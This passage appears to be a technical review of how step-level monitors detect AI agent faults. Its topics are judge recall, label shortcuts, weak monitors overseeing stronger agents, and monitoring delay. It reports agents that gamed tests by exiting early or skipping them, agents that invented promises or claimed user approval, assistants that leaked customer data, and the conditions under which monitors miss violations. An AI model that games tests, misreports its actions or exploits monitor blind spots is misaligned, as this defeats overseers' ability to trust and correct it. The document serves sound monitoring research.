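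The simulated desk lets the agent issue a refund without checking eligibility, as a real payment system would. The customer gets the same reply as in a correct run. A judge that reads only the request and the reply can't detect this fault, because its input is identical in both cases. The fault is a useful control because any sound measure of detection should be zero for this judge.

Recall didn't come out at zero. The reply-only judge, a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 34–76% of the runs with each kind of fault that left the reply unchanged. Mohammadi therefore also reports a second measure:

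paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged.

A clean parent is the correct run into which the program injected the fault. The measure resembles recall minus the false-positive rate, but it compares each faulty run with a clean run of the same case. The table gives the measure in percentage points.

| Injected fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge, recall | Reply-only judge, paired discrimination | Step-checking judge, recall |
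|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops early | Yes | 100% | 66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 | 18% |

The reply-only judge tended to flag runs that ended in a refund, even when they were clean. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean refund runs, but none of the 50 clean runs in three of the four scenarios that call for escalation. The two hidden faults with high recall occur only in refund cases, where the judge flagged most runs anyway. In October, Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four hidden faults fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was still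 zero.

The step-checking judge was the same model, but it received the full run and an instruction to check every step against the procedure. It caught all 200 hidden faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination equals its recall. It named the right step in all 209 runs where it caught a fault in a step the agent had carried out. Location is harder to score when the agent stopped early, because the fault is an action that never happened. The label for these runs is the last step the agent took, and in 34 of its 48 flags on them, the judge gave a step number outside the run.

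Zero flags in 100 clean runs is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. The 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%, which would be far too high if faults were rare.

A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, whereas always naming the same step would be right in at most a third of the faulty runs. Its step numbers were informative even though its flags were not, so a developer has to test detection and localisation separately.

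### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

The two 14B judges differed in their instructions as well as their input. To isolate the effect of the instructions, Mohammadi gave the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was right. Paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was 69 points, compared with 100 when the judge was told to check each step. The judge still caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. A monitor should therefore be told explicitly to check each step, even when its input includes them all.

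Neither instruction made the judge good at checking the reply against the evidence. The invented promises came from a list of four sentences, one of which was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The step-checking judge flagged all eight promises of a voucher but only one of the other 42 promises. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. A majority vote over three runs of the judge didn't help, because in 32 of the vote's 42 misses all three runs missed the promise.

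A judge may likewise accept an invented claim from the database agent, such as "The user has approved the change" when no approval exists, even with the whole conversation in its input. Models newer than Qwen2.5-14B, which dates from 2024, are probably better at this. GPT-5.6-Terra found nearly all the unsupported steps in the test by Guo and colleagues.

The setting is scripted, and each faulty run contains only one fault. The faults are changes to tool calls and replies, not written intentions to break a rule. To check realism, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 cases itself. A rule-based program found faults in 13 of them, all early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 injected early stops in the October rerun. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, a combination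 the injector never produces. The judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the program passed. Each of those four repeated a tool call, so some of the flags may have been right.

The sample is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge. Even so, the drop from 88% to 46% is a reason to doubt that perfect scores on injected faults would carry over to an agent's own mistakes.

### Nine kinds of reasoning error

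Wang and colleagues tested whether their monitor, which calls a judge once per paragraph, could find the first bad step in a reasoning trace. Human annotators had marked that step and its type of error in each of 450 faulty traces. Some errors arose naturally in maths problems, and others came from four attacks that plant a wrong answer, mislead the model about the problem or trap it in a loop. Wang and colleagues describe the sample as 50 traces from each of six sources, which would total 300, but the scores are consistent with 50 traces for each of nine kinds of error.

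The table gives the percentage of traces in which each monitor picked the exact faulty step. The first monitor is a process reward model, a model fine-tuned to score the steps of a solution, in this case in maths. The others are Gemini-3-Flash with and without the list of errors in its prompt.

| Kind of error | Process reward model, 7B | Gemini without the list | Gemini with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
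| Misinterpretation | 68 | 92 | 94 |
| Missing constraint | 22 | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong mapping from words to symbols | 52 | 78 | 76 |
| Logical fallacy | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| Calculation error | 70 | 92 | 92 |
| Inconsistency | 94 | 94 | 96 |
| Reasoning loop | 88 | 2 | 94 |
| Drift away from the goal | 88 | 30 | 98 |
| Premature conclusion | 48 | 44 | 92 |
| All | 68.0 | 63.1 | 87.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit from the list comes from loops, drift and premature conclusions. When the prompt did not say that these counted as errors, Gemini did not flag most of them. But they made up at most 1.7% of the natural errors in Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. The list would improve Gemini's score by only about 3 points on that mix of errors. A developer who already knows which unusual violations to expect should name them in the prompt, but ordinary mistakes may need less explanation.

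Every monitor had difficulty detecting missing constraints. A step that ignores a condition can look sensible because the error is an omission. For the database agent, the missing condition would be the user's approval. A 42% score on short maths problems gives little reason to expect good detection in a long conversation where the user stated the condition many steps earlier.

Gemini and the process reward model raised few false alarms on 193 correct maths traces, flagging two and seven of them. GPT-4o flagged 163 with a prompt designed to find factual errors, and that prompt located only 36% of the faults in the main test. GPT-4o located 69% with the prompt by Wang and colleagues, so much of the failure came from using a prompt that didn't suit the task. However, the correct traces were not clean versions of the faulty ones. Many faulty traces came from attacks and the correct ones did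 not, so a monitor could have identified some faulty traces by signs of the attack instead of the error.

It is also unclear how selective the monitor was in the live tests. With GPT-4o as the monitor, one attack's success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 78% to zero and another's from 30% to 3%. The monitor works by stopping the model, so one that stopped every trace would reduce both rates to zero. Wang and colleagues give false-positive figures with this prompt for Gemini but not for GPT-4o.

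Finding the right step also depends on how the monitor divides the text. In one failure, a model looped without writing a blank line, so the monitor treated the whole loop as one step and couldn't interrupt it. A maximum step length would avoid this.

### Steps that change the answer

A step can be wrong without affecting the outcome, and an ordinary-looking step can decide it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step directly and then asked whether monitors could predict it from the text. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

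advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from before it),

where "same answer" means the answer that the original trace reached. They estimated each probability by having the model continue 50 times from that point. A step counts as consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it shifts the probability by more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

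In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but this step changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its eventual answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two self-checks had similar wording, but only the second uncovered a sign error.

Du and colleagues prompted four Qwen models to judge steps and fine-tuned the same four as critics. About 2% of steps in the main test were consequential. They scored the judges and critics by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing gives about 0.02. Because the labels are estimates, even perfect knowledge of the true advantages would score only about 0.6. The best prompted judge scored about a ninth of that. The critics reached 0.28–0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.07–0.10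 on traces that ended in a right one.

A developer might check only the steps that the critics rank highest. Of the top 0.5% of steps, 55–60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8–16% in traces with right answers. Part of the critics' success on wrong answers may come from picking the step that announces the answer, since small models often make one up at the very end.

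Some traces have no consequential step to find. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, because the hint had usually determined the model's answer before the reasoning began.

These results come from small models, and the main tests use maths with the models' longer "thinking" mode switched off. No judge had more than 32 billion parameters. A stronger judge might do better, but fine-tuning larger critics barely improved the scores, which suggests that the text may contain too little information.

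The violations that a values monitor looks for need not be consequential steps. Step B, for example, admits that the user has not approved the update. If the agent had decided on the update well before writing step B, that step would have an advantage near zero, but flagging it would still be correct and would still prevent the update. The consequential step matters more to a developer who wants to find out why the agent broke the rule or restart the agent from before the decision.

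### Shortcuts in the labels

A fine-tuned monitor can find known faults without checking a step against the rest of the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined three benchmarks for identifying which step or agent caused a run to fail. One of them, Who&When Pro, creates faults by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. For ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game, the steps after the fault contain no reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, without using the content of that reasoning.

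A classifier can also find the fault from a step's wording alone. Xu and Gao trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weights for the words in a text, to score each step without seeing the task or the other steps. It found the fault in all 311 ALFAgent runs, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right in only 59% of them. The classifier also found 95% of the faults in 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, whose reasoning doesn't stop at the fault.

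In one of these runs, the agent writes that "the book has been accounted for", although it has not found the book. A reader needs the earlier steps to know that the statement is false. The classifier picks the step anyway, with high weights on words such as "already", "so" and "now". Those words may be a by-product of the injected instruction. Many faulty steps may also state their mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to notice it from that step alone. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

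Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on the ALFAgent labels, twice each. To test what the models had learned, they had DeepSeek V4 Pro fill the empty steps after the fault with reasoning about the task, leaving the fault unchanged. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each monitor named the right step.

| Monitor | Original runs | Reasoning added after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One-step word classifier | 100 | 91 |
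| GPT-4.1, prompted | 59 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64 and 69 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100 and 99.7 | 2 and 1 |

The 1.5B model seems to have relied almost entirely on where the reasoning stopped. After the change, all its wrong answers were steps later than the faulty one. The 8B model had learned something more, since it still beat GPT-4.1. But it may not have compared steps with one another, because the one-step classifier beat both it and GPT-4.1.

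A live monitor can't use the end of the reasoning as a clue, because it has to score each step before the next one exists. The accuracy of a monitor trained on finished runs could therefore drop sharply in live use. The wording shortcut is a greater risk for a step classifier such as the encoder by Wei and colleagues, because the words are available when it scores the step.

Failures that agents produce by themselves are a better test than injected ones. Another of the benchmarks, AFTraj, has 55 of these natural failures and 108 injected ones. A word classifier that read one turn at a time found the right step in 66% of the injected failures and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found it in 48% of the injected failures and 55% of the natural ones. Each was right on 82 of the 163 failures, so the overall score hides this difference. Some of the gap between the classifier's two scores may reflect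 the subject matter, since every coding failure was injected. Among the 68 failures in agentic tasks, the gap was 12.5 points, which could be chance.

These results weaken the case for small classifiers trained on constructed faults, including the guards by Guo and colleagues. Those guards may have scored well by using a shortcut, though these results don't show that they did. A simple check is to train a word classifier on single steps with the same labels. If it scores as well as the guard, the guard's score is no evidence that the guard compares a step with the rest of the run.

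A matched pair would test the approval rule more directly. The developer could put step A, which claims that the user has approved, after one conversation in which the user approved and another in which they did not. A monitor that reads only the step must give it the same score both times, so its paired discrimination is zero regardless of its F1 on other tests.

### When to interrupt

An injected fault has a definite location, but an agent that gradually gets stuck may have no single step at which everyone would interrupt it. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three annotators use the same instructions to mark where a Claude agent needed an intervention during one 56-action run, in which it tried to fix a software bug. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure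 like kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.05, barely above chance.

Modgil also ran LLM judges on the same actions, but scored them against only the main annotator's labels. GPT-5.4-mini never called for an intervention. Two runs of Claude with the same settings gave F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.22 for one type of intervention, so a score from a single run is unreliable.

A published correction affects another part of the study, which used a simulated frustration score to decide when to interrupt. The software had no way to register recovery, and the score never decayed during the tests, but the first version attributed the persistently high scores to agents that never recovered from difficulty. The correction doesn't affect the annotators' disagreement, though a single run can't show how common such disagreement is.

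A monitor's timing is easier to test with a rule about approval, because the monitor has to intervene before the command changes the record. A value such as "don't waste the user's time" has no such deadline, so a developer would need several people to label many runs, and should report how much they agree alongside the monitor's score.

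## Experiments on monitors weaker than the agent

A monitor is often less capable than the agent it watches, either because the developer wants a cheap monitor or because a weaker model seems easier to trust. This difference in ability is the capability gap. When a weaker monitor misses a violation, it may have lacked any of three things, which the database agent can illustrate:

- understanding of the step: the agent writes "I'll upsert the row", and the monitor doesn't know that an upsert overwrites an existing record;
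- knowledge of the task: the monitor understands the command, but nothing in its input shows that the database is live or whether the user approved;
- the right question: the monitor has all this information, but its prompt asks only whether the step looks dangerous, and a routine update doesn't.

How well a monitor understands the agent's reasoning depends on the monitor's capability. The developer can give it the knowledge it needs and the question to answer, although a capable monitor may work out for itself what to check.

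### GPT-4o as a monitor of a stronger model

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could monitor a reasoning model far more capable than itself. The agent, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, was still in training. Its tasks were to add features to a code repository so that a set of tests would pass.

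During training, the agent found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Both spread to nearly every task. The monitor, GPT-4o, read each whole run rather than individual steps and decided whether the agent had tried to cheat the tests.

| Monitor | Input | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Approximate precision |
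|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40 | 80 | 60 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning as well | 93 | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning as well | 17 | 6 | 12 | 83 |

Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The agent was often blunt there. In one run, where it ended the program early, the agent wrote, "This is unnatural but tests might pass", which a monitor needs little programming skill to find suspicious.

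The researchers made the labels with a simple text search, which they wrote once they knew what the two hacks looked like. The hacks that GPT-4o missed in the actions were therefore not hard to detect for anyone who knew what to look for, but GPT-4o was given only a general question about cheating. A general question is still useful because nobody can write a search for a hack they haven't seen. The same prompt caught several rarer hacks, including one where the agent replaced a whole software library with a fake version. Precision is hard to interpret because the table counts a correct flag on any other hack as an error.

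A wider capability gap may not fully explain GPT-4o-mini's 12%. The model often returned no label, and Baker and colleagues suspect it had trouble with instructions and long prompts. GPT-4o's misses weren't always failures of understanding either. In one published example, it identified the early exit but passed the run because the agent had also written some correct code. The team used the first prompt they tried and thought a stricter version would probably do better.

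Recall also depended on the agent. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o monitored a less advanced agent by reading only its reasoning. GPT-4o's recall approached 100% as the agent trained, because the agent became more open about cheating while the monitor stayed the same.

### How monitor size and reasoning effort affect the results

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the study by OpenAI researchers mentioned earlier, varied the monitor and the agent separately. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises it. The study has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types:

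- The researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint to the prompt, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
- They set a problem that has few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the agent used.
- They test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated.

The study's main metric is

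g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

Yan and colleagues used the same metric, g-mean² (recall times the true-negative rate), to score OwlSight. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a coin flip scores 0.25. Like AUROC, g-mean² doesn't depend on how common violations are, so it is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. If 1 step in 1,000 is a violation, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 8% and a g-mean² of 0.891. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47% but g-mean² only to 0.899.

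In tests that add a hint, the researchers also have to estimate how often the hint influenced the answer. Suppose the agent gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the times the agent gives that answer with the hint. The metric uses this ratio because a monitor can't detect the hint's influence in runs where it had none.

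Larger and more capable monitors generally scored higher at monitoring the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Reasoning monitors also improved when they reasoned for longer. With o4-mini as the agent, they improved faster when they could read the agent's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answer. Longer reasoning probably helps most when the monitor has informative text to reason about.

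Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, suggest one reason why a more capable monitor could do better. An agent doing long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down, and a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the working. By the same logic, a weaker monitor would be unable to follow the reasoning wherever the agent leaves out something that only a stronger model knows.

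Agents are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. OpenAI studied the effect of size by training models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then giving them all the same reinforcement learning tasks in maths, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and any small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". A developer could narrow the capability gap between agent and monitor by choosing a smaller agent instead of a larger monitor. The evidence for this is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

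Monitorability also improved when the agent was asked a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while its earlier reasoning was still in its context. The improvement was larger for agents that had reasoned only briefly. Most of it came from the reasoning the agent wrote in response, rather than from its final answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

In two large training runs, reinforcement learning at the scale of that time did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Guan and colleagues later traced an apparent decline late in training, seen on one test, to noise. The test measured sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and the study had kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to increase it. Even when an intervention has no effect, about half the estimates come out positive by chance. The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs under each condition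 to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to compute the score. With this method, the late results contained too few real effects to report.

These comparisons support the common-sense view that a better model makes a better monitor, but they don't establish why. A larger monitor may interpret more of each step correctly, have more knowledge about the task, or be better at inferring what the researchers want it to check.

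### A test where the right question mattered more

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine language models as monitors of an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes leaks one customer's data to another. Each monitor read a customer's request for a personal detail and the assistant's response, then decided whether to approve or block the response. The task was so easy that understanding should hardly matter. The responses were short and followed templates, and there was no reasoning trace to read.

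Xu first worked out how well any monitor could do. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of replies when there is no leak and *P*₁ the distribution when there is one. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of replies. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Balanced accuracy then has a limit:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

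A monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the rates at which it blocks leaks and clean replies. By definition, that difference can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), so balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + TV/2.

Xu could set TV directly. When a leaked value is another plausible value for the same detail, the reply looks the same whether or not it is a leak, so TV is 0 and no monitor can beat 50%. When the leaked value belongs to the wrong kind of detail, as in "your delivery address is O+", TV is 1 and a monitor can score 100%. A 20-line program does so by checking whether the value is on the list for that detail.

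The language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy on these obvious leaks. The best reached 70%, and the models fell 30–49 points short of the optimum. Some of the more capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time, which produces a balanced accuracy of about 50% on any test.

The size of the shortfall showed no detectable relation to capability. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1. But with only nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The true relation could therefore be fairly strong, and Xu notes that only large effects are detectable in a sample this small.

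Xu got better evidence by adding one sentence to the prompt, which asked whether the stated value was the right kind of value for the detail requested. Across the seven models tested with and without it, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The gap to perfect accuracy shrank by 61%, from 41.1 points to 16.2. The models stayed at chance on replies where TV was 0, as they should, so the added sentence had not revealed the answer. Xu can't explain the remaining 16.2 points, some of which may be due to a lack of capability.

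A second experiment separated the effect of what a monitor knows from the effect of what it is asked. It used leaks that no monitor could detect from the reply alone. Some monitors also received the customer's true stored value. Others received a replay, in which the system answers the same request again after someone has changed the other customer's data. If the reply changes, it must have depended on that data. The table gives average balanced accuracy in per cent, with and without an explicit rule for making the comparison.

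| Information given to the monitor | No rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| The reply and a replay | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| The reply and the stored value (six models) | 68.2 | 100.0 |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to predict the value the replay would produce. Its prediction matched the real value only 1.2% of the time, and when it was wrong it had usually repeated the value it had already seen. More reasoning can't make up for not having the real value. Even with the correct value in its input, one model scored only 49%.

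A judge of the database agent therefore needs to see the conversation and be told to check the agent's claims about approval against it. Mohammadi's support-desk test also supports this conclusion.

A question that works well for one kind of violation may not work for another. Xu repeated the replay experiment with sycophancy, reversing the user's stated opinion in the replay. With the replay and a rule, the models averaged 83.9%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o scored 99% without the rule and 89% with it. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but only 50% on sycophancy. When Xu extended the sessions to as many as 64 turns, two of seven models lost accuracy, by up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved.

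These results show that a monitor can fail even on an easy task if it isn't given the right question. They don't rule out that capability matters when the steps are hard, because no strong agent wrote the replies and nothing in them required expert knowledge. The monitors ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Working out what to check without being told is arguably a capability too, and newer models may be better at it.

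Powerful judges can make this mistake too. Two frontier models judged an earlier version of Xu's test to be free of clues, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A simple statistical test detected the bias, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

### Training the agent to be easier to follow

A developer can train the agent to write in a form that a weak monitor can use, instead of improving the monitor. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (May 2026), Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, to write a marker followed by their current best answer whenever that answer changed. Two more markers indicate whether the model will continue reasoning or stop.

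To create the training examples, the researchers cut off existing traces after each paragraph and made the model answer immediately. They inserted each answer into the trace at that point unless it matched the previous one, then fine-tuned the model on the result. The models did at least as well on their tasks as before. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, Qwen's score rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

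The safety test used Hazardworld, a game in which the agent must reach objects on a grid while obeying constraints such as "Avoid Water". The monitor was a set of rules that Cui and colleagues built from the outcomes of actions in training runs. Whenever the agent marked a proposed action, the monitor checked it and stored the latest safe one. If the agent finally chose an unsafe action, the monitor replaced it with the stored one, or with no action if none was stored.

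The rules classified actions with an F1 of 99.54%. In more than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe action, the agent had proposed a safe one earlier. The agent's success rate rose from 46% to 96% with the monitor in place, but stayed at 46% with the markers alone.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the markers. The rules could check the agent's final action without them, and blocking unsafe actions would also have prevented violations, but the main comparison doesn't include a monitor that only blocked. The markers' particular contribution was to give the monitor something safe to substitute, so the agent didn't have to restart its reasoning.

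Language-model monitors still performed poorly on the marked traces. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, to label stretches of the agent's reasoning as leading to safe or unsafe actions. Its F1 at different points in training ranged from 12% to 66% on marked traces and from 22% to 49% on ordinary ones. The markers probably helped a little, but they didn't show which squares were dangerous, information that was built into the rule-based monitor.

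The same small model did better at a simpler job, deciding when another model should stop working on a maths problem. It could learn to do this from just the sequence of marked answers and the number of lines between them. It removed up to half of the reasoning that was no longer useful.

This approach depends on several conditions:

- The developer has to fine-tune the agent. Prompting it to use the markers didn't work, and neither did reinforcement learning alone.
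- The answer or action has to be short enough to repeat in the trace. A command that changes one record would fit, but a long report would not.
- A rule has to be able to tell whether the proposed action is acceptable.
- The agent has to use the markers reliably. When the researchers inserted the stop marker themselves, Qwen obeyed every time in Hazardworld but only 55% of the time in a cooking game.

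For the database agent, the monitor could extract each proposed update and look for a matching entry in a log of approvals, without evaluating the agent's reasons for the change. Such a lookup would be much harder to write for a value like "be fair to the customer".

### What GPT-6 Astra adds

Astra's monitorability is lower both on tests that encourage it to evade a monitor and on the standard evaluations, in which OpenAI does nothing to change the signals the model gives to its monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card that reports the decline on the standard evaluations. Shorter answers don't seem to fully explain this decline. According to the system card text quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6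 Sol at most output lengths.

A more capable monitor can only partly make up for the decline in how much incriminating information the reasoning contains. It may understand difficult text better, but it has to infer missing information from the agent's actions or the rest of the context. OpenAI's choice of its strongest model as monitor may help with such inferences.

Lower monitorability also makes it harder to judge whether the agent has improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be, but if the flags relied partly on the reasoning, a less revealing trace would also lead to fewer flags.

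### Monitors that never follow the argument

Encoder classifiers and embedding scorers don't work through an agent's argument, so the capability gap between them and the agent is about as wide as it could be. They may still be useful. Xu's 20-line program and the rules in Hazardworld have no general ability either, and both were almost perfect because a person had turned the question into a simple check.

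A classifier learns what to distinguish from its training labels. If those labels mark the right distinction and the words of the step reveal it, the classifier may do well however capable the agent is. Guo and colleagues' small trained guards, which are generative models and not encoders, beat larger prompted ones on their test. An embedding scorer is much less flexible, since it always measures how close a text is to its reference texts.

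Xu extends the limit on accuracy to cover monitors that can make only certain distinctions. For any such class of monitors *H*,

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ TV*ₕ*,

where TV*ₕ* is the largest difference that any monitor in the class can achieve between its flag rates on bad and acceptable cases. This makes it possible to separate the limits of a method from a poor choice of settings.

The production drift guard in Frias's audit had a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the best threshold would have raised it to 58% at most, so TV*ₕ* was no higher than 0.16 on those texts. If a careful reader could have classified every pair correctly, the cosine score accounted for about 42 of the 50 percentage points by which the guard fell short of perfect accuracy, and the threshold for only 8. The score works the same way however capable the writer of the texts is.

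No published experiment seems to keep a classifier or embedding scorer fixed while the agent becomes more capable. The closest evidence is ReasoningShield's lower F1 on commercial models' traces, but ReasoningShield is a generative guard, and the drop could come from unfamiliar writing rather than a capability gap.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving several agents of different ability the same tasks and rules. The researchers would compare the recall of a classifier trained on the weakest agent's steps with that of one retrained on each new agent's steps, at the same false-positive rate. If retraining restored recall, the problem was unfamiliar text. If it didn't, the researchers could give a strong LLM judge the same steps and context. Catching the violations would show that the evidence was there and the classifier couldn't use it. If the judge missed them too, the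 agent might have left the evidence out, or the judge might have needed a better question.

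## Delay and cost, and whether the agent should wait

A more capable judge usually detects more, but it also tends to take longer and cost more, and a step-level monitor adds that delay and expense at every step. The user notices the delay only if the agent has to wait for the verdict, but an agent that doesn't wait may cause harm before the verdict arrives.

### Synchronous, parallel and asynchronous monitoring

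Let *v*ₜ be the time the monitor needs for step *t*, and *g*ₜ the time the agent needs to write that step. The added delay depends on the arrangement:

- Synchronous monitoring makes the agent wait for each verdict before it acts. The added delay is the sum of the verdict times, *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ.
- Parallel monitoring scores a step while the agent writes the next one, and can interrupt. The agent pauses only if it finishes the next step before the verdict arrives, so step *t* adds max(0, *v*ₜ − *g*ₜ₊₁).
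- Asynchronous monitoring reviews the steps after the agent has acted, and adds no delay.

Suppose the database agent takes 40 steps of 5 seconds each, so an unmonitored run lasts 200 seconds. If the agent waits for a judge that needs 1.2 seconds per step, the run takes 48 seconds longer, or 24%. If the judge runs in parallel, it checks each step while the agent writes the next, so only the final check adds time, 1.2 seconds. If the agent wrote each step in 0.8 seconds, the parallel judge would fall another 0.4 seconds behind on each of the first 39 steps, and the total delay would be 16.8 seconds. A monitor that needs 0.2 milliseconds per step adds only 8 milliseconds to the whole run even if the agent waits every time, so there is little reason to run it in parallel.

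Parallel monitoring can flag a step too late to stop the action. If the database agent writes step B, in which it admits that it has no approval, and sends the command at once, the record changes while the judge is still reading. Parallel monitoring prevents the update only if the agent reveals its plan at least one step before acting on it. A safer version scores the reasoning in parallel but holds every tool call until all pending verdicts are in. Once the command is ready, the agent waits only as long as the judge needs to finish.

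*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) describes the Latent Critic, which takes this overlap further. The critic is a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's own model, and processes the same tokens while the model writes a tool call. When the call is complete, the critic writes a short label, such as "ungrounded: date" if the user never gave the date, and the system can block the call before it runs. Writing the label is the only step added after the call, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe the extra delay as negligible.

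With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the critic's AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.915 for a separate fine-tuned judge of similar size. At a threshold strict enough to limit false positives to 1%, the critic caught 39% of the invented details and the judge caught 28%, so both missed most of them. The method also requires access to the agent's weights, and it checks only whether the agent chose a suitable tool and whether the details of the call came from the user.

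The timing of monitoring affects delay much more than cost. A judge that scores 40 steps does the same work whether or not the agent waits, and parallel monitoring can waste some of the agent's work, since an interrupted agent has to discard what it wrote while the judge was scoring. Asynchronous review is cheaper mainly because the judge can read each finished run once instead of 40 times, or read only a sample of runs.

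### Measured delays

Published timings come from different tasks and hardware, so they give orders of magnitude but cannot rank monitors with similar speeds. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for monitors of a model that answers questions about pictures. An attacker had trained the model so that a hidden trigger in the picture turns its reasoning towards a wrong answer. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for monitors that check whether an agent's final report overstates what it did, for instance by summarising a file it could not open. Hossain and colleagues timed NEXUS, their monitor of planned tool calls.

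| Monitor | What it reads | Hardware | Added time | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The agent's activations, already captured | CPU | 0.12–0.18 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| NEXUS | A structured plan | CPU | 0.205 ms (median) | Hossain and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5V | A trace and its picture | 4 extra H20 GPUs | 0.14 s | Zhang and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | A trace | 2 extra H20 GPUs | 1.42 s | Zhang and colleagues |
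| GPT-4o-mini | A whole run | Provider's API | 2.13 s | Xu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A whole run | Provider's API | 3.11 s | Xu and colleagues |

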